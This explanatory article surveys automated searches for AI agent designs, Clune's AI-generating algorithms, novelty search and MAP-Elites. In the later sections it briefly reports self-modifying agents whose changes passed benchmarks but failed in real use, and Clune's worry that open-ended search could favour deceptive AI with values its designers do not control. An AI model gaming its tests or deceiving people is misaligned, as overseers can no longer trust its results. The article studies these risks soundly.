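# Open-ended search and archives of diverse designs as a way to find better AI agents

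## What does it mean to search for agent designs with an archive?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large pretrained model to carry out a task, such as repairing software. People write most of these programs by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also built automated searches that propose new agent programs, test them and use the results to propose better ones. Several of these searches keep an archive of earlier designs and their test scores, including designs that did badly, so the search can return to any of them later. The practice comes from research on open-endedness, which studies processes that, like biological evolution, keep producing new and worthwhile things with no fixed end point.

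### Model and scaffold

An agent has two parts, a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large pretrained model, usually a language model, that supplies the reasoning. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the ordinary code and prompts that present the task, run the tools the model calls and return the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "agent" in this sense. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's numerical parameters and Σ for the scaffold, which is divided into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

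The search in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) began from a very simple coding agent with two tools. One ran Linux commands, and the other viewed, created and overwrote whole files. A prompt gave the location of the code, a description of the problem and how to run the project's tests. Suppose the problem is that programmers cannot loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator`, a component of the web framework Django. The model outputs a text-search command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the matches. The model then outputs a call to view a file, followed by a new version of it, which the scaffold saves. This continues until the model has finished.

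Most agent design searches change only the scaffold and leave the model alone, because retraining it is expensive. Changing the scaffold can improve results a lot. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds on the same 500 repair tasks, and it solved 63.5% of them in the first and 34.9% in the second. But how good a scaffold is depends on the model. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% in the first scaffold and 34.4% in the second, so it did slightly better in the one where Devstral-2 did much worse.

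### The search loop

Each round of a search has the same four steps:

1. Choose a design from the archive as the parent.
2. Modify a copy of it to make a child.
3. Test the child on a set of tasks.
4. Store the child in the archive with its score.

The rule for step 1 is called parent selection, and the agent or model that carries out step 2 is called the meta agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on one benchmark, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

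An invented example shows why a search would store weak designs. Agent A, the starting point, solves 20% of the test tasks. Three ideas for improving it come up in turn, and the table shows the result under each of three rules for which designs to keep.

| Round | Change | Keep everything | Keep only the latest | Keep only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a test for the fault before repairing it | A → B, 17% | A → B, 17% | A → B, 17%; B discarded |
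| 2 | Shorten long output from tools | B → C, 6% | B → C, 6% | A → C, 8%; C discarded |
| 3 | Draft several repairs and submit one that passes the agent's own test | B → D, 34% | C → D, 11% | A → D, 21% |

Agent B does slightly worse than A because writing tests uses up time. Agent C does much worse because the shortened output cuts off error messages. The idea in round 3 helps only if the agent has a reliable test for choosing among its drafts. A search that kept every design can return to B, which writes such tests, and reach 34%. A search that kept only the latest design has to build on C, where the missing error messages also keep the new idea from working. A search that kept only the best design discarded B in round 1 and has to build on A, which has no test to choose among the drafts.

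Agent B is a stepping stone, a design that the search later builds on to reach a better one, even though B is not the best itself. The lineage (chain of ancestors) of the 34% agent runs from A through B to D.

The search that kept everything was also lucky, since it could have spent round 3 on A or C. A large archive spreads effort over many poor designs, and where every useful change raises the score immediately, building on the best design reaches a good one sooner. The success of an archive search therefore depends heavily on how it chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues favour parents that have high scores and few working children so far, while giving even the weakest design in the archive some chance of being chosen.

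### Where the idea comes from

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) make the same point in *Open-endedness*, using wings as an example. A conventional evolutionary algorithm selects candidates for their progress towards a goal, such as walking fast. If it finds a precursor to wings that doesn't increase walking speed, it discards the precursor and so loses whatever might have evolved from it. Evolution on Earth had no such goal, and over billions of years it produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence.

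Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that grew out of this thinking. It looks for many good solutions that differ in behaviour, and each candidate competes only with others that behave similarly. Stanley and colleagues give the example of searching for all the ways a robot can walk and the best version of each. Engineers have used such a repertoire of gaits to let a damaged robot switch quickly to one that still works.

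An archive of agents need not be diverse in this sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every child that can still edit code, even one that behaves exactly like its parent. A quality-diversity search would first need a way to measure how two agents differ.

### The two benchmarks

Many results on agent design search come from two sets of programming tasks. One of them, *SWE-bench* (2023), tests repairs to existing software, using 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives a bug report or request and the code as it was before a person repaired it. Its repair succeeds if it passes all the hidden tests, including some that the old code failed and some that the old code already passed. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

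Some of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of them and kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues use this smaller set, known as SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are mostly small. An experienced engineer could complete around 90% of them in under an hour, according to the research group Epoch AI.

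Polyglot tests how well agents write new code in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Aider (2024), a project that makes a coding assistant, gave seven models all 697 exercises that the teaching site Exercism offers in those languages, and kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. In most tasks the agent writes a solution in a single file. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that the standard benchmark allows a second attempt after the model has seen the test results from the first. Zhang and colleagues count only the first attempt, so their figures are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

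SWE-bench Verified has become a less reliable benchmark. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the human repairs from memory. These problems make a rising score weaker evidence of improving programming skill. They affect comparisons of scaffolds around a single model less, because every scaffold faces the same flawed tests and uses a model that has memorised the same material.

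### How far to trust a score

Testing every new agent on a whole benchmark would be slow and expensive. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350 per agent, so they tested in stages. Each agent first attempted 10 tasks to check that it still worked, and those that passed attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140.

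A score on a sample of tasks is an estimate of the share that the agent would solve in the long run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for its standard error, the typical size of the gap between the estimate and the true rate, when each task is simply passed or failed:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the standard error on 60 tasks is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the agent could easily score from 28% to 52%. The standard error is about 15 points on 10 tasks and about 3.5 points on 200.

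The measured difference between two agents' scores includes the errors in both. If each score has a standard error of 6.3 points and the agents attempted separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 8.9 points. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this error, because they tend to fail the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it is 6.3 points.

The simple formula, however, assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller found that on some benchmarks with related questions, the true error was up to three times as large as the formula gives. The 60 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment all come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, so the formula may understate the error in its scores.

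Even a full benchmark leaves some noise, because an agent does not do the same thing each time. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They made two attempts at the `Paginator` problem with the model on a setting meant to remove randomness. The outputs were identical for 93 tokens (fragments of words), then differed in the wording of a sentence. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

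Searching also biases the reported score, because the highest scorer among dozens of agents is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The best Polyglot agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which was not chosen for its score, got 14.0% and 14.2%. Luck could explain the best agent's drop, as could changes that happened to suit those 50 tasks. Either way, most of the improvement over the starting agent remained on the full benchmark.

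### Three separate claims

*Darwin Gödel Machine* claims that keeping an archive helps a search, that such a search is open-ended, and that it will accelerate. These claims need different kinds of evidence, but discussions of these systems often conflate them.

**An archive helps.** The way to test this is to run searches that differ only in what they keep and how they choose parents. Zhang and colleagues made two such comparisons:

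| What the search builds on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest working agent only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent only | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Building only on the latest agent achieved almost nothing, and it fell too far behind the full system for the sampling of tasks to explain the gap. The full system's advantage over building on the best agent is less certain. On Polyglot it is 8 points with 50 tasks, which is less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as separate samples. Each score in the comparison also comes from a single search, and chance strongly affects how a search turns out. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its result was not just luck. The searches also differed in spending,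 with the full system costing about $22,000 on SWE-bench and the search that kept only the latest agent about $10,000.

The claim that **the search is open-ended** means that new and worthwhile designs keep appearing as the run goes on. A higher final score cannot settle this, because an archive could be very useful in a search that still comes to a halt. Stanley and colleagues doubt that an archive is enough. In their view, quality-diversity searches stop finding new designs within days, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk or to cross a maze. Natural evolution avoids this by creating new problems along with new solutions. Trees were one answer to the problem of survival, and their existence made the giraffe possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds on fixed sets of tasks, where scores could not exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve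 together with the agents, but leave this to future work.

**The search will accelerate.** This claim means that each gain makes the next one larger, faster or cheaper. The argument for it is that changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so a better coding agent should also be better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running a version that kept the archive but had the original agent write every modification. It scored 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot, below the full system on both. That is some evidence that improved agents make better modifications, but not that the search accelerates, since a search can finish higher while its gains shrink from round to round. Showing acceleration would require giving early and late agents the same parent to modify and the same budget, and finding that the late ones improve it more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment,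 the foundation model, archive and parent selection rule were fixed, so any speed-up had to come from the scaffold alone.

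## Why think AI could come from algorithms that generate their own designs and challenges?

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches over one part of an AI system, the scaffold, and tests each version on tasks that people chose. Jeff Clune, who later co-wrote the paper on that system, had already argued for a much broader approach, "AI-generating algorithms", in *AI-GAs* (2019). These would start from simple ingredients and produce general AI by inventing its structure, its way of learning and the challenges it learns from. Clune defines general AI roughly as AI at least as smart as people.

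Clune contrasts this with the "manual path". Most researchers, in his view, discover building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as a better memory module, and assume that someone will eventually put them together. He doubts that combining them will be manageable. There are very many possible combinations, a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and engineers would struggle to find a fault in a machine with hundreds of them. The work might occupy a very large team for decades, while the research world rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

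### Clune's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. As data and computing power grow, learned components replace hand-designed ones.
2. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence under the right conditions.
3. Researchers can find a version of that process cheap enough to run on the computers they will have.
4. Therefore an algorithm that searches for architectures, learning algorithms and learning environments together could produce general AI, perhaps sooner than the manual path.

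Computer vision is Clune's main example of the trend. For decades engineers wrote the code that picked out edges and textures in an image, and algorithms learned only how to use them. Around 2012 networks began to learn these features too, and the learned features worked better. By 2019 an automatic search had also found the network architecture with the best score on ImageNet, an image classification test that experts had spent years optimising for.

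In each of these cases, people still chose the data and the measure of success, and accuracy on labelled images is easy to measure. The trend is good evidence that a search can take over one more component when there is a clear score, but weaker evidence that it can take over every component at once in pursuit of general intelligence, for which nobody has a clear score.

Clune thinks his path is more likely to succeed first, but with "high uncertainty", and he expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term. He argues that his path deserves more research even if it comes second, because nearly everyone was working on the manual path and an algorithm that produced intelligence from simple beginnings would help explain how intelligence arises.

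### The three pillars

Clune gives the name "pillars" to the three things he wants to automate: architectures, learning algorithms and learning environments.

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its units and connections. An architecture search proposes an arrangement, trains a network with it, and uses the network's accuracy to decide what to try next. Clune thinks such searches could find structures like convolution, a human invention in which a network applies the same small filter all over an image.

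Learning algorithms are the rules by which a network changes with experience. Clune wants an outer loop to improve those rules while the network learns particular tasks in an inner loop. One of his examples is forgetting, which happens because a network that learns a new task usually overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. Clune and his colleagues built networks in which some neurons control how fast connections change. The outer loop can then produce a network that switches learning off in the parts that hold older skills. They later extended this work to a sequence of 600 tasks.

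Learning environments include training data, tasks and whole virtual worlds. In one experiment, Clune's group trained a "teacher" network to generate images from which a "student" network would learn to read handwritten digits. They adjusted the teacher based on how well the student then read real digits. People could not recognise the generated images as digits, but the student learned from them four times faster than from real ones.

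The teacher network had a definite target, but Clune thinks aiming directly at general intelligence would not work. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail, so there would be no way to tell from the scores which ones to breed. Clune prefers algorithms that keep inventing new problems along with their solutions, as his group's POET did with obstacle courses for simulated robots. He expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to one of these problems. He does not know what such an algorithm should reward. His best suggestion is to favour environments that experienced agents still have to learn but master faster than beginners do.

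### What evolution shows, and what it cost

Natural evolution took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and Clune calls the computation it required "unfathomable". He expects researchers to save orders of magnitude by working out what drove evolution and leaving out the rest. Computers also keep improving, and he cites Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use more computing power have tended to work best in the long run. But nobody knows which features of evolution mattered, so the saving can't be calculated, and even a millionfold reduction might leave far too much computation to run. Clune concedes that a shortage of computing power favours the manual path.

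He does have a good answer to the related worry that a wasteful search would produce AI that needs enormous amounts of data to learn anything. Evolution was slow and wasteful, but it produced doctors who can learn to recognise a new disease from a few cases.

Another difficulty is that we have only one example of evolution producing general intelligence. It proves that an unintelligent process can do this, but not how often it does. Anyone able to ask how often must live on a planet where it worked, and would see the same success whether it happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. A faithful copy of evolution might therefore repeatedly produce nothing more complex than bacteria. Some steps look less dependent on luck, because crows and octopuses solve problems with brains that evolved largely separately from ours, and humans could have existed without them. But we have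 no similar second example for language or science.

Clune quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote that "we have been able to study only one evolving system" and would have to look at artificial ones to find general laws. Clune makes the same argument about intelligence. This is a reason to build AI-generating algorithms and study what they produce, but it doesn't show that they are likely to succeed soon.

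### The success of pretrained models

The foundation models behind most of the progress since 2019 were built in a way closer to the manual path. People chose an architecture and a training method, collected a huge dataset and trained one large network on it. If this approach leads to general AI, an algorithm that invents everything itself may be unnecessary.

Clune partly anticipated this when he wrote that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, and that if a system learned everything else from them, it would look more like an AI-generating algorithm than like manual engineering. This makes his thesis hard to refute, because even a success for the manual path could count as evidence for it. Foundation models learn their skills from data, but people still chose the architecture, the learning algorithm and most of the data, which are the things Clune wanted to automate. So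 the models' success counts against his guess about which path is faster.

His prediction that AI would need a great many learning environments has held up better than his prediction that making them by hand would be extremely slow and expensive. AI developers now buy thousands of hand-made environments, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* by the blogger invertedpassion (2026). Data companies hire experts, for example in cross-border buyouts, to design realistic tasks and the criteria for marking them. Invertedpassion puts the industry at $10 billion and says AI agents are beginning to help with the work.

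The manual path is also becoming more automated. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI assistance accounts for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR gave the figure "with substantial uncertainty", and Anthropic, which commissioned the work, redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is right, AI can speed up its developers' research without inventing its own challenges.

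### Must a superhuman AI be open-ended?

A stronger reply to the success of pretrained models is that they cannot go all the way by themselves. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this case from Google DeepMind. They call a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer who can nevertheless learn from them. Their argument has five steps:

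1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People keep discovering new things without end, so a superhuman AI must be able to do so too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot, because an observer who had learned the patterns in the data would eventually find nothing new in its output.
4. Nobody is likely to be able to collect in advance a dataset that teaches open-ended discovery, because people seldom record in full how ideas develop.
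5. The fastest route to superhuman AI therefore combines foundation models with algorithms that keep generating and testing new things.

The argument about fixed datasets depends on who is observing. Hughes and colleagues assume an observer who can model the whole training set, which no person can do, and they grant that a model may look open-ended to people with limited memories. They count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, but they note that an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never find such a program novel. So an all-knowing observer would count neither AlphaGo nor the pretrained models as open-ended, while an ordinary person might count both for a time. Hughes and colleagues add that models' limits show up on narrower tasks such as planning, but their evidence for this comes from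 models of 2024 and earlier.

Even if a superhuman AI must make endless discoveries, an ordinary training run might produce it. Clune similarly distinguishes searching endlessly from producing intelligence. A search for a machine that passes the Turing test, which requires it to seem human in conversation, would stop when it succeeded, and an algorithm that invented new music forever might never produce intelligence. Hughes and colleagues use their claim about datasets to connect what a superhuman AI can do with how people build it. They present it as a claim about efficiency and do not say that a suitable dataset is impossible.

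They also predicted that improvement from scaling up training on passive data alone would "soon plateau". Developers did not test this prediction cleanly, because they also began to train models by trial and error in environments like those invertedpassion describes. That shift fits the view that fixed data is not enough, but it does not show that developers need an open-ended algorithm, because even a long list of environments written by experts is finite.

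Under this definition, if an AI's discoveries went beyond what people could learn to understand, it would stop being open-ended for human observers just as it became more superhuman. Hughes and colleagues accept this and say that nobody should want to build such a system. Their claim that open-endedness is "essential" to superhuman AI is therefore partly about the kind of superhuman AI they think is worth having.

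### Language models inside the search

Hughes and colleagues both extended and changed Clune's argument. Clune had imagined a process that begins almost from scratch, though he suggested that internet access might help it. In the newer version, a foundation model proposes changes during the search and judges which results are interesting. Because the model has learned from human code, it can make the kind of edit a programmer might make, whereas a random change would usually break the program. It has also learned from human writing what people find interesting, so its judgments are a possible answer to the question Clune left open about what to reward.

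Hughes and colleagues give Voyager as an early example. Its language model sets itself a series of tasks in the video game Minecraft and saves working programs in a library to reuse later, without any change to the model's weights. Another example, FunSearch, evolves programs that express new mathematical results. Each worked in a single domain, and in 2024 the group still considered evolving code in a more general setting an open problem.

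Starting from a pretrained model makes the compute objection less serious, because the search begins with much of what people have already learned. It also weakens the argument from Darwinian evolution, which worked without human knowledge and without selecting for what was interesting. Human culture is a closer precedent. Selecting designs by human tastes may also exclude the strange early designs that an open-ended search is meant to find.

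Agent design search uses only part of Clune's programme. The Darwin Gödel Machine searched for better scaffolds instead of better architectures, and it did not search for learning algorithms or environments. This may be enough to produce a better coding agent. It is probably not enough for general AI, because a scaffold can only draw on what its model is able to do, and a fixed set of tasks has a maximum score. General AI would still need new environments and better learning algorithms. Clune points out that a recurrent network, one that feeds its own activity back into itself, can in principle carry out any learning algorithm, so one sufficiently general architecture might be enough, without architecture search.

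Models are not yet good at inventing learning algorithms. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI in which models tried to match a recent training method that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 models on 45 research tasks and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pretraining. Scores are low partly because a perfect score can mean zero error, which may be unattainable. Neither test involved an archive search, so the results show how capable the models are but not what a search could do with them.

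### Recursive and Sakana AI

Clune now pursues this programme at Recursive, a company he co-founded with chief executive Richard Socher and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors. On its website, Recursive repeats his two main premises from 2019: that Darwinian and cultural evolution both "grow an archive of interestingly different discoveries", and that AI-driven processes replace hand-designed methods as data and computing power grow. It concludes that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, and plans to start with AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company's experiments will cover both the AI's own code and its scaffold.

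Recursive had $650 million in funding but no published technical results when it announced its plans in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It published results in June, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system trained a small language model to the previous best performance 1.3 times as fast. In a contest to train another small model as quickly as possible, it cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Loop Daily (2026) relays a post in which Clune says the system follows the principles of open-ended and AI-generating algorithms and also closed 18% of the gap between existing code for graphics chips and the theoretical optimum.

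It is hard to say how much those principles contributed. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930, a gain of 2%. Recursive's gain in the timed contest was just under 3%. Isolating the effect of open-ended search would require running the same model on the same contest and budget, with and without it. The gains may also be specific to small models. Prime Intellect says in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it lacks strong conviction that methods from such contests would scale. In his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) also distinguished short optimisation runs from research systems that truly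 improve themselves.

Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo in June 2026. It also appeals to evolution, arguing that human thought developed under strict constraints, so the lab will aim for the self-improvement method that needs the fewest trials. Clune, by contrast, describes evolution as extremely wasteful of trials. Both descriptions can be true, since each animal had to survive on little energy while the process as a whole went through an immense number of animals. In that case, the constraints are a better reason to build agents that use few resources than to limit the number of trials in the search.

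Sakana AI's program-evolving system ShinkaEvolve solved optimisation problems with only 150 samples. Other projects cover Clune's pillars separately. In 2024 a language model working in an evolutionary loop wrote DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training models on human preferences. In Digital Red Queen (2026), language models write programs that compete in the game Core War, so each new program becomes a challenge for later ones. Sakana AI has also published a paper in *Nature* on The AI Scientist, a system that carries out experiments and writes papers about them. None of these projects automates all three pillars together.

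The company is less consistent about efficiency when it discusses ALE-Agent, which won a programming contest against 804 people. It credits the win partly to "massive inference-time scaling", meaning the agent used a lot of computing power while it worked. Later it says the agent won by learning from its failures and "not by burning more inference". The company also openly describes what has gone wrong in two years of such work, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use.

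### Doubts and refusals

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, thinks self-improvement still depends on people. In an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), he says that people decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at checking its own results. If it cannot tell whether a new design is good, an open-ended search may stall after one round. This is a particular problem for the newer version of Clune's argument, because a model that can identify an interesting idea may still be unable to tell whether it works. Clune tells Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

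Salvaggio questions the term "self-improvement" by asking what the "self" is. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only its scaffold, so the "self" it improves is narrow.

Others object to the goal. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Clune himself wrote in 2019 that his path was more dangerous than building AI by hand, because designers have less control over the values of an AI they did not build piece by piece, and because competition in a simulated world could favour deception and violence. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the question. He continues because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, thinks open-ended methods can also uncover the failures of AI systems, and believes someone will build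 self-improving AI whether or not he does. The last reason is weaker coming from a founder of Recursive, since the company's work makes that prediction more likely to come true.

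## Why might keeping diverse designs work better than chasing the best score?

Clune's programme and the Darwin Gödel Machine both assume that stepping stones matter. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulated robots, small neural networks and computer-generated pictures, and predates searches over agents built on language models.

### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive if following it leads a search away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when you pull. You escape by pushing your fingers together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

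In their main experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm began with very simple networks, changed them at random and gradually made them larger. In one version, it bred from the robots that finished closest to the goal. But the maze had dead ends that ran towards the goal, so a robot that drove into one scored well, while a robot that had started along the real route scored badly.

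In the other version, the algorithm ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley call this novelty search. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were very novel when they appeared. The experimenter has to choose a behaviour descriptor, the measurements used to calculate how far apart two robots are. Lehman and Stanley used each robot's final position and defined the distance between two robots as the square of the straight-line distance between their final positions.

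For a small invented case, let k be 2 and put the goal at (2, 4), behind a wall. Three earlier robots finished in the dead end below it, at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two new robots, P and Q, are compared with those three:

| New robot | Distance to goal | Squared distances to earlier robots | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, at (2, 2) | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Q, at (6, 1) | 5 | 25, 16, 26 | (16 + 25) / 2 = 20.5 |

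A search that selects for closeness to the goal would breed from P, while novelty search would breed from Q. If the only way round the wall passes near Q, novelty search has made more progress, even though it never measured the distance to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, and added a control that chose parents at random:

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
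|---|---|---|
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random parents) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, aiming for the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. On the medium maze, it always worked but took three times as many tests as novelty search. When two-legged robots had to learn to walk, those from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance.

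These results are better evidence for diversity than for keeping old designs as parents. The archive in novelty search records where robots have already finished, and new robots descend from the current population. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 robots, overwriting the oldest entry to make room for each new one, the search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

### MAP-Elites

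Novelty search does not reward improving a design it has already found. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, looks for the best design of each kind and breeds directly from its archive. It has become the most popular quality-diversity method, according to *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024).

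The user first chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random designs, test them and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of the design in it.
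3. Test the copy and measure its features.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, store it there. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever design performs better.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Here is an invented run on a two-by-two grid. The robots are short or tall and light or heavy, and the score is speed in centimetres per second.

| Parent | New robot | Cell | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
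| None | A | Short, light | 50 | Fills an empty cell |
| None | B | Tall, light | 10 | Fills an empty cell |
| A | C | Short, light | 60 | Replaces A |
| B | D | Tall, heavy | 40 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | E | Tall, light | 5 | Discarded, since B is faster |
| D | F | Tall, heavy | 90 | Replaces D |

B is slow because it keeps toppling over. D has weights in its feet that keep it upright, and F adds a longer stride, which only a stable robot can use. So F, the fastest robot in the grid, descends from B, the slower of the two starting robots. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded B immediately, and would later have rejected D because C was faster. The cell for short, heavy robots is still empty at the end, perhaps because no such robot can walk or because the search has not found one yet.

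B survived only because the grid recorded height. If weight had been the only feature, A and B would have shared a cell and the algorithm would have kept A. The invented coding agent from earlier scored 17% but wrote its own tests. MAP-Elites would likewise have kept it alongside the 20% agent only if some feature put the two in different cells. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by storing every working child.

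### Evidence for stepping stones

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. MAP-Elites sorted the networks by two features, their connection cost and how far they divided into separate modules. The researchers ran MAP-Elites and three other searches 20 times each, with the same number of tests. MAP-Elites found the best single network, beating even an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune describe these data as preliminary.

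Most of the networks' parents were in nearby cells, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks passed through many different regions of the grid. We would expect this if stepping stones matter, but it does not prove that they do, because every design has ancestors and these routes may have been among many that would have worked.

A more direct test is to stop designs from moving between cells and see whether the results get worse. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did this in 2015 with the Innovation Engine, which used MAP-Elites to evolve images, with a cell for each kind of object. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites produced higher-scoring images in each cell than a separate search for that cell did. They call it "goal switching" when a descendant of a design in one cell becomes the best design in a distant cell. The experiment is good evidence that moving designs between cells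 helps, at least with images. But images of different objects share many features, such as symmetry, and designs with less in common would benefit less from the exchange.

The best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from a small set. They could publish the results, and other visitors could continue from any published picture. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these pictures again, using the same algorithm but replacing the visitors' choices with a score for similarity to the target picture. Each run lasted up to 30,000 generations, with a population ten times the size of Picbreeder's.

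| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs when it was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search that scored images by their similarity to a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would make this worse, because it would give the doughnut an even lower score.

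It is harder to answer the objection that Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after someone had already found it. Nobody on Picbreeder had to produce that particular picture, and Woolley and Stanley say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. They respond that Picbreeder's main achievement was a steady supply of interesting pictures, and that a search should not be judged by whether it can repeat one of them. That is reasonable for a search with no goal, but people who run agent design searches have a goal, and the Picbreeder experiment cannot show that they would reach it sooner by ignoring it.

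In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the same challenge with an algorithm that kept a large set of good but different pictures. It matched pictures made by users far better than a search for similarity alone did. So the earlier search failed partly because it discarded almost everything that did not yet resemble the target.

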